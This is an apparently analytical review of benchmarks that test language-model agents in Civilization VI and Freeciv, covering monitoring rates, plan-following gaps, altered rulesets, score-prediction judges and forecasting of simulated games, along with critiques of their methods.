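The agent plays using 76 tools, commands that fetch information or change something in the game. Each tool returns text, and the agent never sees the screen. A typical turn takes 5 to 15 tool calls, so a full game of 300 or more turns takes thousands.

A human player notices many things without trying, such as a new religious symbol over a city, but the agent learns how close its rivals are to winning only if it calls the tool for victory progress. Andrews and colleagues call this difference the *sensorium effect*. According to *civ6-mcp*, Glama's page documenting the tools, the agent automatically gets a report of damaged units, finished production and threats near its cities when it ends a turn. It is most likely to miss slow changes far from its borders.

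Wilkinson (2026) describes one such game in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*. The agent had a strong trade network, many allies and a diplomatic victory within reach, but for about a hundred turns it didn't notice French culture spreading across the map. Its peaceful responses then failed, and on turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons, but France still won by a different route.

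Every agent also receives the same playbook, over 200 lines of advice that the team refined across ten games. It explains how to organise a turn, sets targets for expansion and exploration, and recommends checking diplomacy, victory progress and the spread of religion every 20 turns. To end a turn, the agent must fill in a diary that includes its plans for the next five to ten turns.

### Three wins in 23 games

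The team ran 23 complete games in April 2026 against the game's built-in AI. All four models are now well behind the best available.

| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats with no victory check in the last 20 turns | Score for carrying out plans within ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
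| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | Not scored |

Three wins are too few to rank the models, because differences this large could easily be due to chance. Final scores don't distinguish the models either, since scores varied about as much between games with the same model as between games with different ones. Andrews and colleagues therefore focus on two measures of behaviour.

### How often agents checked on their rivals

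The Proactive Monitoring Rate (PMR) is the share of an agent's calls that it spends on the overall state of the game:

PMR = strategic monitoring calls / all calls except infrastructure calls.

Monitoring calls include those for diplomacy and victory progress. Infrastructure calls, such as ending a turn, don't count. The models' averages ranged from 0.96% to 2.13%.

An agent that followed the playbook exactly might have a PMR about as low as these. Three checks every 20 turns come to 45 calls in a 300-turn game. At ten calls a turn, the agent would make 3,000 calls, or about 2,700 without the ones that end turns. If it did no other monitoring, its PMR would be 45/2,700, or 1.7%. PMR also falls when an agent gives more orders to its army, even if it checks on its rivals just as often.

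The timing of victory checks is clearer evidence. An agent following the playbook would check 15 times in 300 turns, but the models averaged between 3.7 and 10 checks per game, or one every 30 to 75 turns. However, Glama's list of tool descriptions includes a recommendation to check victory progress every 20 to 30 turns, so an agent that checked every 30 could have been following that instead.

In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the agent made no check during the last 20 turns. Infrequent checking alone would produce roughly this result, since an agent that checks every 40 turns misses half of all 20-turn periods. In the other 12 defeats, the agent checked during those turns and still lost. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that more checks might not have prevented the eight defeats without a late check.

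### How often agents carried out their plans

The second measure, called the Reflection–Action Gap (RAG), compares the plans in an agent's diary with what it does next:

RAG@*K* = (*Y* + 0.5*P*) / total commitments.

*Y* is the number of commitments the agent carries out within *K* turns, and *P* is the number it partly carries out. If an agent makes ten commitments, carries out five and partly carries out two, its score is 60%. Despite the name, a higher score means a smaller gap.

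With *K* = 10, the three models with enough plans to evaluate scored between 48.2% and 65.8%. Together, they scored 40.8% after five turns, 57.7% after ten and 63.4% after 20. The agents therefore completed some plans late, but 27.5% of commitments remained undone after 20 turns. One agent planned to found its second city and another planned to check victory progress, but neither did so within ten turns.

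The sample is small, with 142 commitments from 13 games, and the team didn't choose the diary entries at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the commitments, and one of the researchers agreed with its labels for 92 of 100 sampled commitments.

A more serious problem is that dropping a plan can be the right decision. If an enemy appears next to an agent's settlers, the agent should probably delay founding the city, but the delay would lower its RAG score. An agent that stubbornly carried out every plan would score 100%. A low score could therefore come from either forgetfulness or good judgement, which is a considerable drawback for a study of whether agents reason about a changing game.

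### What a failure to act shows

Earlier work had found that models often fail to use what they know. *BALROG* (2024), a set of six game environments, identified this "knowing-doing gap", and *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied it in simple decision problems and tic-tac-toe. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) attributes the gap to failing to combine facts, being distracted by irrelevant cues or choosing the wrong next goal, depending on the system and situation.

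The *CivBench* playbook told agents to check victory progress every 20 turns, so agents that missed a check had been given the advice. A missed check also doesn't show that an agent couldn't reason, since it might be able to work out how to stop a religious victory but never learn that one is near. It might have lost track of the instruction among thousands of calls, or judged that other calls mattered more.

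Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to separate such causes in a small maze, where the model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and the value it placed on each situation from its choices. They then measured

belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action,

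with both values calculated from the model's estimated beliefs. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its estimated beliefs became less precise after reasoning, so a clearer idea of where it was can't explain the improvement. In three examples, the model correctly reported that its way was blocked and still chose to go that way.

The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 45% of the actions the model took after reasoning in new situations, compared with 25% for random guessing. The three examples are easier to interpret because the model's output included the relevant fact, but its action went against it.

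*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gives models tasks that require an external tool and records separately whether a model recognises that it needs one and whether it uses one. It then takes the share of cases in which the model recognises the need but doesn't use a tool, and subtracts the share in which it uses one without recognising the need. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for one Qwen model and 1.96 for the version that reasons before answering.

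Researchers could use the same method with *CivBench* by copying an agent's conversation at several points in a game and asking each copy whether it should check its rivals' progress now. If the copies usually said yes but the original agent did not check, the problem would be a failure to act on the advice. If the copies said no, they might have forgotten the advice or had a reason to ignore it, and researchers could ask them which.

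### What success with a playbook shows

Good play would be just as hard to interpret. The playbook recommends two cities by turn 40 and four or five by turn 100, and it describes settlers as usually the best thing to produce when an agent is behind. Claude and GPT averaged 4.67 cities at turn 100 and Gemini averaged 4, so all three met the turn-100 target. This expansion could come from instructions, recall or reasoning, as in DSGBench, whose prompts also recommended settlers.

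The tools do some of the reasoning too. One tool on Glama's list scores possible city sites by their yields, water, defence and resources, then returns the best five. An agent that founds a city on an excellent site may have picked the first site the tool returned. Other tools rank tiles for new districts, prioritise jobs for builders and estimate the damage from an attack.

The team considered it impractical to run the same agents without a playbook as a control, because only 21% of its early runs finished. Those runs also used much more basic software, so they don't show how much the playbook helped. A better control would keep the playbook's instructions for operating the game and remove its strategic advice.

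Comparing win rates reliably would take many more games. *AgenticSTS* (2026) reports one comparison in which a language-model agent won six of ten games with written notes on useful skills and three of ten without them, and even that difference could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between win rates of 60% and 30%, researchers would need about 40 games in each condition. At $31 to $229 per game of *Civilization VI*, those 80 games would cost roughly $2,500 to $18,000.

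Giving every model the same playbook and tools makes comparisons between models fairer, but the results apply only to that setup. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend either keeping the setup fixed or varying it systematically along with the model. In their example from programming, six leading models differed by 4.9 percentage points in one setup, while switching one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to another setup raised its score by 9.5 points.

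A useful variation for *Civilization VI* would be to send the agent a victory report automatically every 20 turns. If the agent then stopped its rivals in time, its main problem would have been failing to check the victory report. If it read the reports and still lost, the problem would more likely be its decisions or a position it could no longer win from.

### Live play and memorised strategy

*CivBench* describes the training data on *Civilization VI* as "extensive", with a decade of guides and forums, and the data on Freeciv as minimal. Andrews and colleagues accept that models may have absorbed strategy from the *Civilization VI* material. But they reply that an agent must adapt to a live game it can only partly see, so the test measures its behaviour more than what it has memorised.

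Hiding part of the map is a good safeguard against agents replaying memorised sequences of moves, but not against agents using strategies they recall from guides. Players who write guides can't see the whole map either, and much of their advice is about coping with that, such as sending out scouts early and keeping soldiers near the border.

The reply works better for the two behavioural measures than for wins and scores. An agent can read that religious victories are easy to miss and still not call the tool. If anything, extensive training data makes the missed checks more striking, because the models had probably read that warning many times. But all three wins were technology victories on one map, and a remembered research plan could have contributed to any of them.

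### No scripted player for comparison

Even the win rate is hard to judge, because the team tested no random or scripted player for comparison. The agents won three of 19 games on their most-used map. That would be slightly above average in games with eight equally strong civilizations, where each would win one game in eight, but poor against fewer or weaker opponents.

Simple players can be a useful baseline for judging agents. *CausalGame* (2026) tested several simple policies, including random choice, and their results overlapped with those of the weaker language-model agents. In Connect Four, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* used two opponents of known design, a random player and a search program of moderate strength. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also played *Civilization VI*, each won all ten games against the random player and lost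 all ten to the search program, so either result alone would have been misleading.

The *Civilization VI* experiments, like the *Civilization V* ones, lacked a fixed-plan player. A script that follows the playbook literally could serve as one. It would found cities on the highest-ranked sites until it met the targets, research technologies in a fixed order, check victory progress every 20 turns and respond to threats in a few set ways. Running it with and without the victory checks would show whether checking helps, at least for a player with simple responses.

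### The same maps every time

Each scenario fixes the map seed and the game seed. Nineteen of the 23 games used Ground Control, a standard-sized map with one large continent. The other four used Snowflake, a smaller six-armed map with stronger opponents, where only military victory was allowed.

Fixed maps make experiments easier to repeat. When two agents start in the same place, neither benefits from richer land, so researchers need fewer games to detect a difference between them. The games still diverge, because the models don't make the same choices every time. Of the 13 measures compared on Ground Control, only the amount of the map explored by turn 100 differed clearly between the models.

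The 19 games were all played on one map, so they provide little evidence about other maps. An agent might check its rivals more often on islands, where it meets them later, or less often when it has a war to manage. The playbook may also suit Ground Control better than other maps if the team refined it there.

Snowflake can't fill this gap because it differs from Ground Control in shape, size, difficulty and victory rules, any of which could explain a change in results. The agents won none of their four games on Snowflake, but they would have had about a 50% chance of winning none even if they were as likely to win each game there as on Ground Control.

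Fixed maps also become less useful as tests once they are public. The team has released its scenarios and complete game logs, which lets others check the results. Future models may train on those logs, and could then locate rivals and the best city sites without scouting. New map seeds would prevent this, but they would not stop models from using memorised strategies.

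## Changing the rules: Freeciv rulesets and adjustable games

None of the agents described so far had to cope with a change in the rules of a Civilization game. Freeciv is the easiest of these games to alter, because its rules are in plain text files that anyone can copy and edit.

### What a ruleset controls

Freeciv21 divides a ruleset into 12 files, including separate ones for units, buildings, technologies and terrain. Rulesets are detailed. In Freeciv's multiplayer rules, for example, one line of *game.ruleset* makes each citizen eat two food a turn, and another sets the square of a city's working radius to 5, which produces the usual 21 tiles. Raising it to 8 would add the four corners, for a total of 25.

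A single word in the same file sets the price of research. Let *n* be the number of prerequisites a technology has, counted all the way back. With the word "Classic" and a base cost of 20, the price is

20 × (1 + *n*) × √(1 + *n*) / 2,

and with the word "Linear" it is 20 × *n*. A technology with three prerequisites costs 80 under Classic and 60 under Linear. With 63 prerequisites, the prices are 5,120 and 1,260, so an agent that had learned to avoid late technologies because of their cost would need to think again.

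Freeciv's developers warn in this file that the built-in AI "may not cope well with anything more than minor changes". Freeciv21's *Rulesets Overview* says the AI is supposed to handle all sane variations, but might play less well outside the standard rulesets, classic and civ2civ3. Since the built-in AI usually supplies the opponents, an agent could win more often under edited rules just because its opponents play worse.

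### Classic and civ2civ3

Freeciv comes with the older classic ruleset and civ2civ3, the default in Freeciv 3. Civ2civ3 starts from the rules of *Civilization II* and moves towards those of *Civilization III*, with slower and steadier growth.

Under civ2civ3, settlers use up two citizens instead of one, and cities must be at least three tiles apart. Most units need food, but according to Freeciv's guide to the ruleset, each city supports at least four of them free, so this seldom matters early on. Technologies take less research if the player has an embassy with a nation that already knows them. Celebration only increases a city's trade, whereas under classic rules a celebrating city can grow every turn.

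Switching rulesets can also change players' starting units. According to Freeciv Wiki's *Freeciv Classic Ruleset*, players begin with two settlers under the classic rules. Under the settings that came with civ2civ3 in Freeciv 3.0, they begin with one. To test the effect of the rules alone, a researcher has to give every player the same starting units under each ruleset.

### When the first settlers pay for themselves

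The cost of settlers shows how one rule alters an opening. Suppose every tile yields two food, which is what each citizen eats, so the centre tile leaves two food a turn for growth. Suppose also that production is never a problem, and that settlers walk for five turns, as in the first section's example.

Freeciv's guide to an earlier version of civ2civ3 has growth tables for both that ruleset and the classic one. Under classic rules, a city needs 20 food to grow from one citizen to two, so the first settlers are ready on turn 10. They start a new city on turn 15, and by turn 20 the player has made up for the time spent walking.

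If settlers use up two citizens instead of one and nothing else changes, the city must reach three citizens first, which takes another 30 food and delays the settlers to turn 25. Two small cities together have four surplus food a turn and need less food for each new citizen than one larger city does, so they grow faster and make up the ten tile-turns lost on the walk by turn 43. Without growth, the calculation in the first section applies, and the new city never makes up the loss.

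Civ2civ3 partly compensates by letting cities grow with less food. A small city needs 20 food for each new citizen and keeps 10 of it each time it grows, up to four citizens.

| Rules | First settlers ready | Loss made up |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Turn 10 | Turn 20 |
| Classic, but settlers use up two citizens | Turn 25 | Turn 43 |
| Civ2civ3 | Turn 15 | Turn 35 |

A rule change tests reasoning only if it is large enough, over the length of the game, to reverse the familiar advice. In a 120-turn game, building the first settlers is worthwhile under all three sets of rules, so an agent that merely repeats "expand early" would get this decision right every time, and switching from classic to civ2civ3 would not expose it. In a 40-turn game, building them would still be worthwhile under classic and civ2civ3, but it would be a mistake, judged by tile count, under the rules that change only the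 number of citizens.

Switching rulesets changes the best time to make settlers more than it changes the advice to expand. Under classic rules, a city without a granary needs 20 food to replace the lost citizen if it makes settlers at size two, and 40 if it waits until size four. Under civ2civ3, settlers use up two citizens, but replacing both takes 20 food at either size three or size four, so there is less reason to make them early.

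The guide to civ2civ3 gives the tile arithmetic and the best city sizes for making settlers, so a language model may have taken the answer from the guide instead of calculating it.

### New numbers, new names and new causes

Civ2civ3 makes several kinds of change, which test different things. One kind changes a number, such as how many citizens settlers use up. An agent can still use what it knows about what settlers do, but it has to redo its calculations with the new number.

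Civ2civ3 also changes names. It calls the Oracle of Delphi the Temple of Artemis, which should not affect an agent that reads the description. It swaps the names of two technologies, Magnetism and Navigation, which is harder to handle because an agent that follows a remembered research order could spend many turns on the wrong one.

The civ2civ3 ruleset changes what celebration causes. Under classic rules, a player can spend trade on luxuries to make cities celebrate, which leads to growth. Under civ2civ3, celebration produces extra trade instead, so an agent that buys luxuries for growth can't fix its plan by adjusting how much it spends.

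An edit that looks like a change to a number can remove a whole mechanism. In the multiplayer rules, for example, the income from trade routes is a percentage, and setting it to zero makes the routes impossible to establish.

### The origin in counterfactual tasks

Researchers tested language models by changing the rules of short problems before they tried this in Civilization-style games. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared models' performance on ordinary tasks with their performance on versions that changed one assumption. In arithmetic, for example, 25 + 36 is 61 in the usual base ten but 62 in base nine. A model that relies on familiar sums instead of understanding addition should do much worse in base nine.

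*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) writes each task as a function,

*f*_w: *X* → *Y*,

which takes an input from *X* to an output in *Y* under a world model *w*. The test keeps the input and changes *w*. In Freeciv, the input would be a position, *w* the ruleset and the output an action.

The survey reports that the original study tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 such tasks. The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, with or without a prompt to reason step by step. They still mostly beat random guessing, so they had some general ability beyond following familiar procedures. All three are far behind the models of late 2026, so how much their performance dropped is a poor guide to how current models would do.

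Later studies found a similar loss when the change altered the correct answer, as the new order of operations did in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. Changes that only disguised a familiar game, such as tic-tac-toe, mostly made little difference.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* also included a comprehension check, a simpler question that tested whether a model understood the unusual assumption. GPT-4 usually passed, so misreading the instructions can't explain its lower scores. Freeciv researchers could do the same by asking an agent how large a city will be after it makes settlers. If the agent answers correctly but then plans as if settlers used up one citizen, it knows the rule but isn't applying it. If it answers wrongly, its play can't show how well it reasons from the rule.

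### Scoreboard traps

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, from October 2026, trained a language model under civ2civ3 rules and tested it under classic rules. The model, a judge, compares two positions and predicts which will end with the higher score. The researchers built it to help train a separate model that plays the game.

An agent needs feedback to learn, but the final score arrives only after 120 turns, when it is hard to tell which decisions mattered. Freeciv also shows a running score, but this falls when a city makes settlers, which discouraged CivRealm's agents from expanding. Suppose one civilization has 30 points and another has 25 because it has just made settlers. If the first finishes with 60 points and the second with 75, the civilization with the higher running score was in the worse position. The researchers call such a pair of positions a *scoreboard trap*.

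They identified traps by replaying saved positions. From each one, their software ran eight continuations to the end of the game, with the built-in AI playing for every civilization, and averaged the player's final scores. Written out, positions *a* and *b* form a trap if

score(*a*) > score(*b*) but *Y*(*a*) < *Y*(*b*),

where *Y* is the average final score. Luck affects each continuation, so the researchers counted only "decidable" pairs, whose averages differed by more than twice the estimated error in the difference.

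Traps made up 26% of decidable pairs under civ2civ3 and 27% under classic rules. The rates are probably so close because traps have the same main cause in both rulesets: new cities and other investments earn most of their points later. In both, the trap rate fell from more than 40% early in the game to less than 10% in the last tenth, as less time remained for investments to earn points.

Some traps occur even when the map is the same. The researchers paired games that an agent had played from the same starting position and compared them at the same turn. Up to turn 69, the civilization that was ahead finished behind in about 18% to 23% of pairs. Traps also occur in other games. The visible lead was misleading in 16% of pairs in chess, where the researchers counted material, and 68% in Othello, where they counted discs.

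### The judge under unseen rules

The judge is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained on 10,800 pairs of civ2civ3 positions. It reads a text description of each position, with the players' scores and the evaluated player's gold, technologies, cities and units. The table shows how often different judges chose correctly in traps. Guessing would give 50%, and following the scoreboard would give 0%.

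| Judge | New civ2civ3 games | Classic games |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on replays | 77.5% | 59.2% |
| Same model without training | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.3% | 48.8% |
| Trained on GPT-5.6-sol's choices | 39.1% | 41.5% |

The general-purpose models did worse than chance under civ2civ3 because they tended to favour whoever had the higher score. Warning them that the score could be misleading raised the frontier models' accuracy to only 32–38%.

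The replay-trained judge kept some of its advantage under classic rules, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra there could be due to chance. So could its difference from a version trained to predict final scores directly, which got 62.2%.

The drop from 77.5% to 59.2% probably overstates the effect of the new rules, because the two tests were labelled differently. Every label in the classic test came from replays, but the civ2civ3 test also included positions from an agent's own games, labelled with the score the agent went on to get. On the civ2civ3 traps with replay labels, the judge was right 68.8% of the time, 8.7 points below its accuracy on the classic test.

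Accuracy on traps alone also omits the judge's mistakes on other pairs. In classic pairs where the scoreboard was right, the judge agreed with it only 74.1% of the time. Traps made up 39% of the pairs in this test, which covered turns 10 to 65. Weighting the judge's two accuracies accordingly gives about 68% overall, against 61% for always trusting the scoreboard. If traps made up only 27% of pairs, as they did over the whole classic game, the same accuracies would give the judge about 70% and the scoreboard 73%.

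The description given to the judge doesn't include the rules, so the judge had no direct way to learn that settlers now used up one citizen, or to work out the consequences. The judge's results show that some of what makes a position promising under civ2civ3 also makes it promising under classic rules. This transfer is useful, but it isn't reasoning about a new rule.

### What the playing agents gained

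The playing agent was Qwen3-8B, another small model. The researchers trained it in stages, first on the last 20 turns of a game, then on the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. At each stage, they compared training on the judge's estimates with training on the final score or the running score.

The judge helped most with 80 turns left, when traps were common and the judge could already distinguish between positions. Training on its estimates raised the agent's final score by 8.94 points, compared with 5.04 from training on the final score itself and 0.83 from training on the running score. The judge was less useful in the opening, where its estimates hardly correlated with the final result. Training on full games therefore used one of the other signals early on and shifted to the judge around turn 35.

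These combinations produced the largest gains in the last stage, 5.21 and 5.15 points, compared with 4.87 for training on the running score. The finished agents were even closer over a full game, where the best combination scored 23.4 and agents that never used the judge scored 23.2 and 23.3. Training itself made a much larger difference, since the untrained model scored 7.4. The best agent that relied on prompts alone, a rebuilt SAGA, scored 13.2, although the game rejected 42% of its decisions as illegal.

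All these games used civ2civ3. The researchers tested the playing agent on 45 starting positions it had not seen in training, but they tested only the judge under classic rules, so it is unknown whether the agent could adapt to settlers that use up one citizen. Finding out would require training a second agent under classic rules for comparison, to show how well a model of that size can play with them.

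### New rules also change the difficulty

That second agent matters because a score can fall under new rules even if a player has forgotten nothing. *RuleSmith* (February 2026) gives a clear example in CivMini, a small game written for the study. Two sides compete on a 7×7 grid: the Empire, which has farmers and soldiers, and the Nomads, who have faster cavalry and earn resources from kills. A side wins by destroying the other's city, or on points if time runs out.

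Twelve numbers are adjustable, including unit costs, damage and the points awarded for each battle. The researchers wanted values that would make the sides equal, so they had language models play each other and used a search program to reduce

*L* = |*w*_E − 0.5| + |*w*_N − 0.5| + 0.5 *w*_D,

where *w*_E and *w*_N are the shares of games that the Empire and the Nomads win, and *w*_D is the share of draws. A perfectly even contest without draws gives *L* = 0, and a contest that one side always wins gives *L* = 1.

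The Empire won every game with the researchers' first choice of numbers. It won 11.3% of 300 games with the default numbers in their released code, and 47.6% of 500 with one set found by the search. Depending on the numbers, winning as the Empire can be trivial, nearly hopeless or roughly an even chance.

The researchers also tested two sizes of the InternVL3.5 model against a scripted player that followed simple rules, such as moving cavalry towards the enemy city. They used one set of numbers that balanced games between language models and another that balanced games between scripted players. Each figure below comes from 100 games.

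| Language model | Its win rate, numbers balanced for language models | Its win rate, numbers balanced for scripted players |
|---|---|---|
| 8B as Empire | 75% | 73% |
| 8B as Nomads | 78% | 62% |
| 2B as Empire | 68% | 65% |
| 2B as Nomads | 69% | 54% |

As the Empire, the models did about equally well under both sets. As the Nomads, their win rate was 15 or 16 percentage points lower with the numbers balanced for scripted players, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Nobody had trained the models on either set, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that those numbers helped the scripted Empire, whose units cost four resources instead of nine and whose farmers gathered twice as much. But all 12 numbers differ between the sets, and *RuleSmith* doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

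If a researcher had trained an agent on the first set and tested it on the second, the same 16-point fall could have looked like a failure to generalise. How hard a ruleset is also depends on who is playing, so a weak reference player can give the wrong correction for a strong agent. The search also found numbers that made games roughly even between a small model as the Empire and a larger one as the Nomads. When the larger model played both sides with those numbers, the Empire won 75% of the games.

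## Predicting how altered worlds unfold: CivWorldBench and ForecastBench-Sim

An agent may play worse under new rules because the game is harder, its plan is weaker or it fails to carry out the plan. Some researchers rule out the last cause by asking models to predict a Freeciv game instead of playing it. The game's built-in AI controls every civilization, while the model reads a report on the game so far and forecasts what happens next.

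A model that only forecasts a game can't issue an illegal order or forget to move its settlers. It can still misread the report, but this seems to be rare. An early version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, from June 2026, asked nine models about the turn the report described, and they made almost no mistakes. Researchers can also continue a saved game with and without a change, then compare the forecasts with an exact record of what happened.

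### Hidden rules in CivWorldBench

In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 475 Freeciv worlds with three to ten civilizations each and paused every game at four points. At each pause, a model receives three snapshots of the world and a summary of the events between them.

The researchers first had to fix the built-in AI. Each civilization has personality traits, such as aggression and a liking for trade, but several had little or no effect in standard Freeciv, and wars rarely ended. Five patches to the source code made the traits affect behaviour, started civilizations at peace and let them agree to ceasefires. The researchers also edited the ruleset to widen the range of traits and allow more kinds of trade route, so the AI in these worlds behaves somewhat differently from the one players have written about.

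The model has to infer three settings that vary from world to world: how often disasters strike, how much food cities need to grow, and how much research each technology requires. It classifies each as low, medium or high. For example, if a city needs 30 food for its next citizen instead of the usual 20, the requirement is 150% of normal, which counts as high.

A question like this is fair only if the evidence contains the answer. Li and colleagues therefore ask about growth only if a city has changed size during the period shown, and about research only if players have completed at least two technologies. They dropped questions about illness because it never appears in the reports and a city could shrink for other reasons.

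They also wrote a program that infers the growth and research settings by working backwards from the game's formulas, and estimates disaster frequency from the number of disasters. It identified 93% of the settings in the main set of worlds. Its accuracy on disasters was 79%, which implies that it was almost always right about growth and research. The program used more detailed records than the reports the models receive, so its accuracy shows that the settings leave clear traces in the game, but not that every trace appears in those reports.

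The same kind of check failed for personality. A statistical model using 33 measures of each civilization's behaviour ranked pairs of civilizations correctly on a trait only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that can't rank civilizations by aggression may therefore be reasoning well from weak evidence.

### Four branches from one saved game

CivWorldBench also asks what would happen if something in the world changed. From a saved game, the researchers run four continuations.

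| Branch | What happens at the start | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Factual rerun | Nothing changes | Gives the outcome without the edit |
| Recheck | Nothing changes | Shows whether reloading reproduces the same game |
| Intervention | For example, a civilization loses large cities | Gives the outcome with the edit |
| Matched placebo | For example, it loses small cities instead | Shows what a similar but minor edit does |

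The researchers compare the edited branch with the rerun because reloading a saved game makes the AI reconsider its form of government. Comparing the edited branch with the original game would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of reloading.

Even a trivial edit can change the order in which the game uses its random numbers, after which the branches diverge by chance. In 56% of the comparisons between a placebo branch and its rerun, the measured quantity was identical. The average difference was less than half the difference produced by fresh random numbers.

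One example starts on turn 60 of a game between Hannibal Barca, Leonidas and Hatshepsut. In an ordinary question, the model estimates the probability that Leonidas forms a new alliance by turn 180, and is told that this happens in 26% of comparable cases. In the intervention question, the model is told that "Hannibal Barca acquires the technology The Republic" and has to make its numerical forecasts again. The technology only allows a new government. The AI player decides whether to adopt it when it next reviews its options, and changing government brings a few turns of anarchy first.

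The main score for interventions, called *capture*, compares two differences. Let *d* be the real effect, meaning the outcome in the edited branch minus the outcome in the rerun, and let *e* be the effect the model predicts, meaning its forecast with the edit minus its forecast without. Then

capture = 1 − Σ|*e* − *d*| / Σ|*d*|.

Suppose losing a large city leaves a civilization with 10 fewer citizens than in the rerun. A model that predicts 14 fewer gets 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A model that predicts 25 fewer gets 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get for predicting no effect. (The actual scoring first rescales the quantities so that it can combine them.)

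### Right directions and wrong sizes

Li and colleagues tested eleven models, and the table gives results for four of the strongest in the main set of worlds, when the reports covered every civilization. The baseline extends the recent trend for quantities such as population and treasury, picks the most common answer for hidden rules, guesses the direction of effects and predicts no effect for capture. For quantities, a score of 0 means the forecast was no better than the trend and 1 means it was perfect, though luck in the game limits even a forecaster with complete information to about 0.68.

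| Forecaster | Quantities | Hidden rules | Direction of effect | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 0 | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 50% | 63% | −0.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 43% | 61% | −0.35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 44% | 57% | −0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 65% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 70% | 76% | 0.13 |

All eleven models beat the trend on quantities but had negative capture. They usually predicted correctly whether an edit would raise or lower something, but they would have done better overall by predicting that it had no effect. GPT-6 Astra, tested on a smaller sample, scored 36.6 on an index that combines all the tasks, compared with 29.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 51.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the manual and tools.

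The results on hidden rules are the most direct evidence on whether models reason about mechanics. On growth and research costs, the eleven models answered between 29% and 43% of questions correctly, close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on growth and 43% on research. Given the manual and a way to run calculations, it scored 66% and 68% from the same reports, so the reports contained much of the evidence it needed.

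It is less clear what the model lacked without this help. A model can't tell that the growth requirement is 150% of normal unless it knows the normal value, so the unaided test requires it to remember Freeciv's formulas as well as reason from them. The manual supplied the formulas, but it also described regularities from 447 other worlds, and the tools did the arithmetic. Giving every model only the formulas would be a better test of reasoning.

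Most models changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real edit. Li and colleagues conclude that the models over-react to being told of any change.

Another possible explanation is that a model answers the edited and unedited questions in separate conversations, and its answers can vary between conversations. If that variation is large, the forecasts will seem to shift by similar amounts whether the edit is real, trivial or absent. The researchers reran the unedited game as a check, but they don't report asking a model the same unedited question twice. GPT-5.6 Sol with the manual and tools distinguished real edits from placebos much better, but it also worked through the edited and unedited forecasts together, which would have kept them consistent.

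CivWorldBench includes a second set of 250 worlds that vary in ruleset, difficulty, map size, number of civilizations and use of teams. About half use the classic ruleset instead of civ2civ3. Claude Opus 5 forecast quantities equally well in both sets, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better in the second. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because nobody had trained the models on the first set and both rulesets have been public for years. If scores had fallen, the new ruleset might not have been the reason, because the other settings changed too.

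### A thousand futures for each game

The later version of *ForecastBench-Sim* keeps the rules fixed and measures the role of luck more thoroughly. In each game, five civilizations, all run by the built-in AI at its "hard" level, play under the classic rules on a 78-by-52-tile map. The researchers ran eight games to turn 60, then continued each one 1,000 times to turn 210, using different random numbers each time.

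The replays show how likely an event was, as well as whether it happened once. Let *q* be the share of replays in which the event occurs and *f* the model's forecast. The score for most yes-or-no questions is

excess Brier score = (*f* − *q*)²,

and lower is better. If two civilizations are at war on turn 90 in 300 of the 1,000 replays, *q* is 0.3. A forecast of 50% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.01, so the second is better. With only one continuation, the second forecaster would look worse whenever war happened to break out.

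The 24 models in the test included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They read a report of about 4,900 tokens, with tables and a log of events but no map. A typical question asks whether one civilization will capture a city from another by turn 90. For comparison, the researchers calculated a base rate for each question from similar questions about the other seven games. This baseline reflects how Freeciv games usually go and uses almost no information about the game in question.

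On 750 questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, the base rate scored 0.074 and the best model 0.103 (lower is better). The models' forecasts correlated with the true probabilities at 0.19, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. The models also did worse than a forecaster that always answers 50%, but the researchers had chosen questions with evenly spread probabilities, which favours that forecaster.

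The gap was wider on numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilization will have. Adding the typical change in other games to the current value gave an error of 0.070, compared with 0.402 for the best model. Models won only on rare events, where nine of the 24 beat the base rate. Those nine gave the lowest probabilities overall, which also made their forecasts of likelier events worse.

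Some of a model's error is unavoidable, because the replays start from the complete saved game, while the model sees only a report that leaves things out. But these omissions can't explain why models do worse than the base rate, which uses even less information about the game. That may be partly because the models answered up to 50 questions at once, with their reasoning set to the lowest level available. In a small check on seven models, more reasoning slightly improved five of them, but all seven still did worse than always answering 50%.

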